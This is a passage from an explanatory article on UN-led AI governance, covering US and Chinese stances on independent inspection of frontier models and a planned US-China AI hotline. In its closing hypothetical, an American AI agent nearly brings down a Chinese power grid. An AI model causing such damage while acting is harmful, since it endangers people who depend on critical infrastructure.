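The UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts in Bridgetown. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to anything there, and neither had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call when it was launched. The newspaper also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan write that both countries had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Both did sign one such initiative, the Bletchley Declaration.

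The United States has become less willing to work through the UN since it led the first resolution in 2024. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. That month in New Delhi, the White House science adviser rejected centralised oversight of AI. A government with this view might accept common terms and comparable tests that each country could use as it liked, but it would be much more likely to resist international inspectors. Guterres's successor could perhaps win American support by dropping independent oversight, but that element would do the most to reduce extreme risk.

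China has been more supportive of the UN, at least on extending AI's benefits to lower-income countries. It led the resolution on capacity-building and nominated a centre for the network. Helping other countries with training and open models wins China allies and customers, and does not require Chinese developers to let anyone inspect their work. China's support for the network is therefore weak evidence that it would accept independent checks on its own frontier models.

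The two governments do discuss the dangers with each other, and Berliner Zeitung reports that they are setting up an AI hotline. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding between the countries with most of the world's computing power, and it may reduce extreme risk faster than a framework with 193 potential members. But it would not alert other countries. If an American AI agent nearly brought down a Chinese power grid, Barbados would learn how to protect its own grid only if one of the two governments chose to share what had happened.
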